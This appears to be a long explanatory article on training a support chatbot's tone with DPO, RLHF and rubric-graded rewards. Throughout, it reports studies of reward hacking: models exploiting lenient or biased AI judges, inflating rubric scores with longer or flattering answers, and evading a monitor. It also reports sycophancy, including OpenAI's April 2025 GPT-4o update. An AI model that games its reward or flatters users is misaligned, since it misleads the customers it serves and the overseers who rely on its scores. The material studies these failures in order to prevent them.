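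The printed code also never shuffles the questions before splitting them, so 49 of the 50 test questions should derive from a single starting question about faster shipping, which makes the test narrower than it looks. The average score of 2.525 is also impossible for 50 whole-number scores, because their mean would have to be a multiple of 0.02. The judge may have given fractions, or the average may cover a different number of replies (40 would fit). And OpenAI didn't score the obvious alternative of skipping the training and giving GPT-4.1 mini the friendly instructions that produced the chosen replies.

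OpenAI presents the example as an illustration of the mechanics, and it works well as one. For real use, OpenAI recommends thousands or tens of thousands of pairs. A business that copied the example's pairs and judge along with its code would learn very little about whether its chatbot's replies were still true.

### What DPO can't do

The DPO loss uses the probabilities of two replies and a label for which one people preferred. It doesn't include the reason for their preference, so the chatbot learns from every difference between the replies. If B is warmer than A and also asks for Ruth's size, which A doesn't, training on B over A encourages both the warmth and the question.

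Sasaki and Sato (2026) describe the mechanism in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training step adds a push towards the chosen reply and subtracts a push towards the rejected one. The pushes cancel where the replies share tokens, so the training acts mainly on the differences. The cancellation is exact only if the preceding text matches too. A and B both contain "The 30-day refund period is over", but B has an apology in front of it, so the pushes on that sentence do not fully cancel. Editing the replies to begin with the same words would make the training signal more specific.

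Standard DPO also doesn't try out new replies during training, so a reply missing from the pairs gets no preference signal, as *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. Its probability can still change, as the probability of "Yes" did when the pair was "No" and "Never". If the shop's chatbot starts telling customers they have a good chance of a late refund, training won't correct it unless a similar reply is already among the rejected ones.

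DPO works better when the pairs resemble what the chatbot would already write. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing both replies from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, the researchers first train the reference model to imitate the chosen replies. The shop can also work in rounds, collecting new replies from the trained chatbot, having people label them and training again. Each round catches some habits that the last one introduced, but the shop has to pay for new labels.

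## Training through a reward model with RLHF

With RLHF, the shop doesn't need to buy new labels for every round. People label replies once, and a reward model trained to predict their choices can then score as many new replies as the shop wants to generate.

### The training loop

RLHF has four steps, and the last three repeat many times:

1. Fit the reward model. Developers usually take a language model and add a layer that outputs a single number, the score r. For each preference pair they minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the chosen reply's score and r_l the rejected reply's. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that a network now computes the scores from the text.
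2. Sample new replies. The chatbot reads a customer's message and writes several replies to it.
3. Score them. The reward model scores each reply, and a penalty of β × log(π/π_ref) lowers the score of any reply that the chatbot now writes more often than the reference model would.
4. Update the chatbot. Training makes the better replies more likely and the others less likely.

The common algorithms differ mainly in what they compare each reply's score with. PPO trains another model to predict the expected score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead subtracts the average score of all the replies sampled for the same message, so a reply becomes more likely only if it scores above that average.

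If the loop were optimized perfectly, it would produce the same chatbot that DPO aims for, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. In practice, RLHF has the advantage of scoring what the chatbot currently writes, including any new habit of telling customers that a late refund is likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as one reason RLHF can do better than DPO when the stored pairs cover only a few of the replies the chatbot now writes. It also notes that DPO needs less memory.

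### How much fresh replies help

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the effect of fresh replies from that of the algorithm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real users' requests to ChatGPT and scored the replies with the same public reward model in every run. For DPO, they used the highest-scoring reply to each request as the chosen reply and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by two AI models.

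| Method | When the chatbot wrote the replies | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | Once, before training | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | With a copy refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | Afresh at every update | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | Afresh at every update | 75.2% | 55.0% |

DPO did at least as well as GRPO here once it had fresh replies, so most of the gain came from the fresh replies. The shop could therefore keep DPO, use a reward model to pick the pairs, and refresh them every few updates. These win rates measure general helpfulness, though, so the gain for tone alone could be smaller.

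Fresh replies help only if the scorer can judge them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested a variant of DPO in which a small, half-billion-parameter model supplied the labels. On Anthropic's preference data, the variant scored 61.3 with stored pairs but only 55.1 with fresh ones. As training went on, the chatbot's replies became less like those the small model had learned to judge. Similarly, a reward model trained only on polite and curt refusals may not sensibly score a reply with six apologies in it.

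### Rising scores and worsening replies

Training pushes the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Some replies score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The longer training continues, the more the overrated replies can matter. The score can then keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

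The classic measurement of overoptimisation is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which first appeared in 2022. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices and then optimised against the proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

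For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The score is back to zero, its starting level, at ln d = a/b, where d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. So if the curve holds that far out, a run that goes on long enough loses everything it gained.

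Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted this curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the data ends. The decline also appears when the training score comes from written criteria. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score rose to 72%.

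A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer which rates every reply too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so picking the top-scoring replies does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the replies training is likely to find. Lambert's course slides list wordy, confident-sounding answers among the typical results. That should concern a shop training for tone, because crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive replies, and a reward model fitted to such labels would start with the same fault.

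Remedies for over-optimisation include combining several reward models and collecting new labels during training, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Neither solves the problem completely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

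### Whether reward models can judge writing

All this assumes that the reward model starts out at least roughly right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) casts doubt on that for writing. It introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The two texts in each pair were meant not to differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length.

| Kind of scorer | Models | Mean accuracy | Range |
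|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
| General language models as judges | 14 | 54% | 42.0% to 68.7% |

The standard models' average is close to chance, even though leading reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench. But the study is weaker than its headline figures make it look. The 81.8% in its abstract is one reasoning model's score on the English pairs, and another got 50.3% on the Chinese pairs. All three reasoning reward models come from the same family. Reasoning by itself can't explain their lead, because general models that reason did no better than those that don't. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 48.1% on the English pairs.

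The standard group has problems too. One of its four members is a reward model for mathematics, and its English results match another model's in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Without both sets of results, the average rises only to about 55%, so the main finding still holds. The average also hides one model's result of 62.6% correct on 1,200 English pairs, which is well above chance.

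The lengths are not really matched either. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Some of the better scores may therefore reflect a preference for longer texts.

The labels matter even more to the shop than the lengths. Eleven trained annotators rated each text from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity, and at least two of three annotators had to agree on which text in a pair was better. The genres range from poetry to advertising, and the closest to customer support are thank-you and apology letters. A scorer could still detect a rude refusal even if it failed to recognise an original poem.

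The benchmark is still hard for newer models. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran several judges, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on part of it, and the judges got between 51% and 64% right.

A second benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), comes closer to tone and gives a more hopeful result. Language models wrote four replies to each request in different styles, varying features such as formality and conciseness. A model then rewrote the request four times, so that each version suited one of the replies. The best standard reward model picked the fitting reply in 70% of pairs, and in 73% of those from ordinary chat. On writing tasks it beat the best of the small language models used as judges, by 67.7% to 62.4%, which reverses the order in WritingPreferenceBench. It picked the best of all four replies only 49% of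 the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 53.1% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench and 66.9% on the chat pairs of RMGAP. The tasks differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the requests in RMGAP make clear which style the user wants. The shop can do the same by including its tone guide in the reward model's input.

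It should then test the reward model on matched pairs that it kept out of training. If each label is right 82% of the time, as in the earlier example of two labellers who agree on 70% of pairs, even a perfect reward model would match only 82% of single labels.

### A small bias in the refund case

Suppose the shop skipped the fact check and collected a new set of votes on the replies to Ruth. Of every 100 people, 90 prefer B (warm and right) to A (curt and right), and 60 prefer C (warm and wrong) to A. With A's score set at 0, the reward model gives B ln 9, or 2.20, and C ln 1.5, or 0.41. These labellers are reasonable judges, since the scores imply that 86 in 100 would choose B over C, but they slightly prefer a warm, wrong reply to a curt, right one.

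At β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and the odds of B against C by about 60 million. How often the trained chatbot sends C therefore depends on whether it can write B. In the middle column of the table, the chatbot starts by sending A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. In the last column, it starts with 90% A and 10% C, and never writes B.

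| | Share of C if the chatbot can write B | Share of C if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 4% | 14% |
| β = 0.5 | 1% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 0% | 86% |

The same scores remove the false promise in one case and make it the usual reply in the other, because GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If the chatbot's four attempts are one B, one C (the false promise) and two As, the average is 0.65. C scores 0.25 below that, so training makes it less likely. If the attempts are one C and three As, the average is 0.10. C is then 0.30 above the average, and training makes it more likely.

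In theory, even if the chatbot initially wrote B only once in a million replies, training would make B more likely than A, because at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of B against A by about 3.5 billion. But the reward model can only score replies that the chatbot writes, and a run with 50,000 sampled replies would probably never produce B.

The shop should therefore worry most about messages that are hard to answer both warmly and correctly. For instance, if the chatbot can't look up the purchase date, a cheerful yes is easy to write, but the correct reply has to ask for the date without sounding like a form. The shop can find where replies like B are missing by reading a few dozen samples for each kind of message. It can then write some and use them for supervised fine-tuning before RLHF begins.

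Reading only a few samples could miss C itself. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example where the reply with the highest reward is the least acceptable of three, but the starting model writes it only 2% of the time. The reward looks sensible until training makes that reply common. With the shop's scores and no B available, if C starts at 2% of replies, training at β = 0.1 raises it to 54%.

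### When training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for this kind of change. It applies to anything that a reply either does or doesn't do, such as agreeing with a user's false claim or promising a late refund. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's replies that do it, and m₀ the average over those that don't. Ideal training makes the behaviour more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The change in its share is

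p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original share and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all replies.

At β = 1, C has m₁ = 1.5. If two-thirds of the correct replies are A and one-third are B, m₀ is (2 × 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.67, so the false promise becomes rarer. If all the correct replies are A, m₀ is 1, so the false promise becomes more common. When β is large, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough to predict whether the false promise becomes rarer or more common, but when β is small, a few replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the rest.

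Shapira and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels. Only comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can create it, and it depends on the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply. Counting wins instead can give the wrong answer. In the shop's first case, C beats two-thirds of the correct replies by 0.41 in log-odds and loses to the rest by 1.79, so its average is −0.33 and training makes C less likely.

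Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from increasing is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is already smaller than m₀. They prove that, of all chatbots no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. For the chatbot that can't write B, the penalty is 0.41, which equals C's lead over A. C would then stay at 10%, which meets the theorem's condition. But one customer in ten would still get a false promise, so the shop would want a larger penalty.

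The penalty also needs a detector, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several replies. The shop's task is easier than detecting agreement in general, because a program can establish that the refund period is over and the detector then only has to judge whether the reply promises money. Vague promises such as "there's a good chance" would still be hard to catch.

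They did test the condition. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the correcting replies a higher average score on most questions, but gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them.

Next they had a model write N replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had received a higher reward and decreased on the others. This supports the theory but is unsurprising, since a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to select it. They also selected among replies instead of training a model on them. In their one comparison involving training, a model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised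 model it started from.

Their most useful idea for the shop is a conjecture that there will be more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also labels the replies, because a labeller who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. The shop can avoid this by having a panel of past customers judge the replies to Ruth's message, instead of relying on a thumbs-up button that Ruth herself would press.

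### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trouble with such a button. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable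 replies.

A reward signal can lose influence when another signal is given more weight, even if the first signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the shop's main reward puts B ahead of C by 1 point, while customers' ratings put C ahead by 1.5. If the ratings have a weight of 20% and the main reward has the other 80%, B leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. At 40% for the ratings, the two replies tie, and at 50%, C leads by 0.25.

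OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because such tests count thumbs-up ratings among their measures and the update had been trained to earn them. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

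Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were concerned about the change in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, considers this the biggest mistake. He was also surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the ratings for years, seemed not to have trained on them in this way before.

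By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

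OpenAI's account is credible because OpenAI admitted a mistake it could have left vague, but the account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the ratings. It said it would revise how it collects and uses ratings to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

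## Replacing preference labels with a rubric and an AI judge

A model trained on thumbs-up ratings or preference labels has to infer what people liked. With a rubric, the shop instead writes down what it wants, and an AI judge checks each reply against the rubric. The judge's verdicts replace the reward model's scores, and the rest of the training can stay the same as in RLHF.

### A five-line rubric for the refund case

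Each line k of a rubric has a positive or negative weight w_k, and the judge's verdict g_k is 1 if the line describes the reply and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

R = [Σ w_k × g_k (positive lines) + Σ |w_k| × (1 − g_k) (negative lines)] / Σ |w_k| (all lines)

The result lies between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* points out that RLVR is the special case where the rubric has a single line with a weight of 1, and a program checks whether the response meets it.

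Here is a rubric for late refund requests, with the verdicts we would expect from a judge that takes each line literally. The last column shows the verdicts for the insulting reply about counting to 30.

| Line | Weight | A | B | C | D | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expresses sympathy about the jacket | +2 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2. Offers help, beyond stating what is allowed | +2 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
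| 3. Reads like an automatic notice | −1 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 4. Blames or mocks the customer | −2 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. Promises or hints at a refund that the policy rules out | −3 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Score** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Score with lines 4 and 5 at −6** | | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Reply B ranks first under both sets of weights. Under the first set, the reply with the insult ranks second and the one with the false promise third, while A, which is only curt, ranks below both. The first three lines of the rubric are worth 5 points together, so a charming reply can offset any penalty smaller than 5. Raising both penalties to 6 puts A ahead of those two replies.

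The order of A and C matters most while the chatbot can't yet write B. Suppose it answers Ruth with one C and three As. GRPO usually divides each reply's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so C gets an equally strong push whether it differs from A by 0.2 or by 0.02. The weights affect only the direction of that push, with the first set making the false promise more likely and the second making it less likely.

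The shop could also leave the promise check (line 5) out of the sum and give a reward of 0 to any reply that fails it. That would be a stricter version of the multiplication Li and colleagues used for sentence length.

### The case for rubrics

A manager can read a rubric, see how much each line counts, and dispute what it rewards. With preference labels, the shop needs a regression to find out whether they reward length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a critical study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, acknowledges that rubrics are easier to interpret and control than a single overall rating.

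A rubric can also give correctness its own line, which a preference label can't do. *Rubrics as Rewards* lists combining objective and subjective criteria among the method's advantages. Different checkers can score the two kinds of line. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. In the shop's case, a program would look up the purchase date and the judge would score the wording.

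An AI judge can also cost less than human labels. At the rates Broukhim and colleagues paid, one human comparison costs about 26 cents. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of grading a thousand medical answers with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, at 45 cents. The shop would still need some human labels to check the judge, but not a new batch for every round of training.

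Early results were encouraging. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training in *Rubrics as Rewards* beat training on a judge's overall ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on a set of hard science questions.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, add that each checklist item should be objective and cover one aspect of quality, because crediting a reply for something it didn't do often harms training more than failing to credit something it did. Even so, in their first experiments the model sometimes earned credit by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

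### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often training exploits a judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% in both.

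Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that the panel unanimously rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the apparent progress was false. These figures are probably low, because a criterion counted as false progress only if all three panel models rejected it.

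The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit for some parts of a criterion that had several, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The shop's rubric should therefore split "apologises and offers an exchange" into two lines. Line 5 also needs examples of what counts as a hint, such as "there's a good chance".

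### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare the model trained with the strong judge to the same model before rubric training, when it could already follow instructions. The panel preferred the rubric-trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when it wasn't.

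Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is unsurprising because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or things it should leave out. A model can include more of what the rubrics reward by writing more, and the answers did become much longer.

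The panel consists of language models too, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. They didn't test whether adding penalties would have prevented the decline. Still, a judge that scores replies only by the rubric will miss faults the rubric omits, so the shop should regularly have people compare old and new replies without using the rubric.

The shop's rubric has 13 of its 17 points on penalties, which should help, but it has gaps of its own. Consider this reply:

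> "I'm sorry the jacket didn't fit. The 30-day refund period is over, but I'd be glad to exchange it. Our courier will collect the old one today."

The reply earns full marks, but if the shop has no courier, it is as false as C. Line 5 doesn't apply because the promise isn't about a refund. A better line would be "Promises anything that the policy or the order doesn't support".

The rubric also fails to separate good replies from very good ones. B scores 1.00, and so does a version of B with four apologies. When every reply in a group has full marks, none is above average, so GRPO gives no training signal. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this by discarding the score. Their feedback model uses the rubric to write general advice, and the chatbot learns to answer as a copy of itself would with that advice in its instructions. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own feedback,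 its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 40.0%, compared with 37.3% for training on scores. With GPT-4o's feedback, however, training on scores did slightly better on that test. GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics and judged the published results, although Ye and colleagues say that a stronger model's judgments showed the same relative trends.

### A judge with a known weakness for polite endings

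In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which features a judge overvalues. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a reply against the rubric from 0 to 1, and a second judge adds 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

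They planted four biases, one at a time, in training on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. The tone bias rewarded blessings and other polite or reassuring endings. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began, meaning the bonus had visibly inflated the score and the feature had become common among top-scoring replies.

| Planted bias | Medical questions | Instruction following |
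|---|---|---|
| Tone | 68 | did not occur |
| Particular words | 91 | 116 |
| A fixed format | did not occur | 301 |
| Praise of the reply itself | 460 | 478 |

The model exploited the tone bias on medical questions sooner than any other bias. Wang and colleagues explain the order in which it exploited the biases by how often each feature accompanied good work early in training. Polite endings were about as common in good medical answers as in poor ones, so ordinary training didn't discourage them. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the model had to discover it even though ordinary training discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the pattern holds within both sets of tasks.

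Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the tone bias, the score reached only 43.2, so the bias eliminated over 90% of the gain. The bonus was worth half of full marks, which is presumably much larger than most natural biases. A smaller bonus delayed exploitation of the word bias from step 91 to step 133.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to have a good tone. In CHERRL, tone was the flaw, and the Scale AI rubrics covered medicine and science. How quickly a support chatbot would exploit a judge's bias toward warmth is therefore unknown. It might happen faster than in these studies, because friendly endings probably do accompany good support replies.

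The problem is hard to catch by reading individual replies, because one polite ending looks harmless. Wang and colleagues gave an AI monitor a few replies at a time from 16 points in each run, and it did not flag the tone bias. An AI agent that could compare early replies with late ones placed the start of the bias at step 75. A person at the shop could also compare replies from the first and last days of training.

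### Making a rubric harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the score. The judge scores all replies to the same message on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. On research questions, dropping about half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, as scored by a stronger judge that wasn't used in training.

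With dropout, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the average score late in the dropout run, so anyone who could run the stronger judge occasionally would have done better to stop that run early.

Random dropping also works better for long rubrics than for the shop's five-line one. C scores as high as B in any step that leaves out line 5. The shop should keep lines 4 and 5 in every step and drop only from the other three.

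A more direct approach is to find and fix the rubric's faults before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a bad answer that earns full marks, as the courier reply does. If another model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics scored the better of two answers higher in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The improvement over one-go rubrics was 4 points on ordinary chat and 13 on one set of mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues also report that training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

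Rubrics that a model writes unaided can reward firm answers that the evidence doesn't support, which matters when the chatbot can't see the purchase date. Qin and colleagues collected 150 tasks that demand such an answer and had eleven models write rubrics for them. An attacking model then wrote unsupported answers. These scored at least as high as an honest answer on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. The rates are uncertain, because changing only the setup of the final checker moved the rate from 33% to 76% on a harder set of 45 tasks. The shop can easily guard against this mistake by having its rubric give credit for asking when Ruth bought the jacket. A line such as "gives a clear answer about the refund" would instead reward the chatbot for guessing.

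### How good the judge has to be

The title of Plesner and colleagues' *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* appears to contradict the Scale AI results. Plesner's team trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 judges, then had three leading models grade the outcome. On average, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored within 1 point out of 100 of those trained with the best judge in each setting. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the leading models would have.

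The findings support a weaker claim than the title suggests. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. An even cheaper judge scored 2.7 points lower on average and 6.2 points lower in one setting, where it produced less than half of the possible gain. Training with the weakest judge made a small model worse.

A judge's agreement with the leading models did not reliably predict whether it would be a good judge for training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3 8B trained well with Gemma as the judge but ended below its starting point when it graded itself.

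Much of the conflict comes from treating a judge's price as a measure of its quality. GPT-4o-mini was both cheap and weak, but newer cheap models can be much better. The rest comes from how the studies measured success. Plesner and colleagues graded the trained models only against rubrics, so their tests would have missed the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric. A cheap judge may be able to apply the shop's rubric well enough, but this doesn't show that the rubric itself is adequate.

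### Whether AI judges agree with people about tone

The closest evidence to the shop's case comes from a study of empathy by Kumar and colleagues, in which experts, crowdworkers and language models answered the same questions about supportive conversations. The models were reliable on the questions where experts agreed, and their answers there were closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' were. Since experts agree most about visible behaviour, "offers help" is a sound rubric line for an AI judge, while "reads like an automatic notice" is the line it is most likely to score unreliably.

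But experts aren't customers, so a judge that matches trained editors could still misjudge how Ruth would feel.

In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) compared AI judges with 102 members of the public. Twenty models answered 100 personal dilemmas and judged one another's answers. The panel's combined ranking matched the human ranking better than any single judge's did. The judges compared answers in pairs, and when the two answers swapped places, the average judge kept its verdict only 49.2% of the time. Those models are old now, and a rubric avoids this problem because the judge scores one reply at a time. A panel may still help with newer models, although the study tested whether it could rank models, which is easier than scoring a single reply.

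The evidence is less encouraging for finer questions of style, since general models did little better than chance on the creative texts in WritingPreferenceBench. An AI judge's verdicts are still judgements, unlike a verifier's, so the shop has to test them on its own chatbot's replies.

### The human judgement in a rubric

With a rubric, people use their judgement to write the criteria and check the judge instead of labelling preferences. Somebody has to decide that sympathy earns 2 points and a false promise loses 6, and somebody has to notice the courier. People also have to check the judge, preferably line by line, by answering the same yes-or-no questions about a sample of replies.

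Overall agreement can mislead when a fault is rare. If 2% of the chatbot's replies mock the customer, a judge that never flags mockery still agrees with people 98% of the time on line 4. The shop should add mocking replies to the sample, as it added warm but wrong ones to test its labellers, and count how many the judge flags.

The audited labels can now help check the rubric. If the rubric scores B above A and most customers chose B, the tone lines are probably sensible. If customers often choose the lower-scoring of two replies with the same facts, the shop has left out something customers care about or given it too little weight. Line 5 needs a different test because customers' taste isn't the standard for it. In the invented vote, 60 people in 100 preferred the false promise to B, and the manager deliberately overruled them by setting that line at −6.

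## When DPO and RLHF are still the right choice

Developers often use RLVR for tasks that a program can check, and DPO or RLHF for tasks where quality is a matter of taste. By this rule, the shop should train its chatbot's tone on preferences. The rule is a decent first guess, but it doesn't closely match how recent models are trained, and the shop may not need preference training at all.

### OpenAI's advice on choosing a method

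OpenAI gave developers a version of this rule in its June 2025 guide to fine-tuning, the one with the Good Vibes Corp example. Its main recommendations were:

| Method | Good for | Not good for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Customising structure or tone, producing a specific format | Tasks with subjective quality, adding new knowledge |
| DPO | Subjective preferences such as tone and politeness | Completely new tasks, tasks without clear human preferences |
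| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Complex specialist tasks, tasks with measurable feedback | Tasks without clear feedback, tasks where the model has no initial skill |

Reinforcement fine-tuning is OpenAI's name for training against a grader's scores. It is broader than RLVR because the grader can be a reward model.

The advice on SFT makes sense if the shop wants a particular tone and can demonstrate it, even though tone is usually a matter of subjective quality. A manager who wants replies like B can write some, and SFT will copy their features. If she only knows that some replies feel kinder than others, she has no examples for the model to copy, but she can still choose between two drafts. The right method therefore depends on what she can supply as well as on the task.

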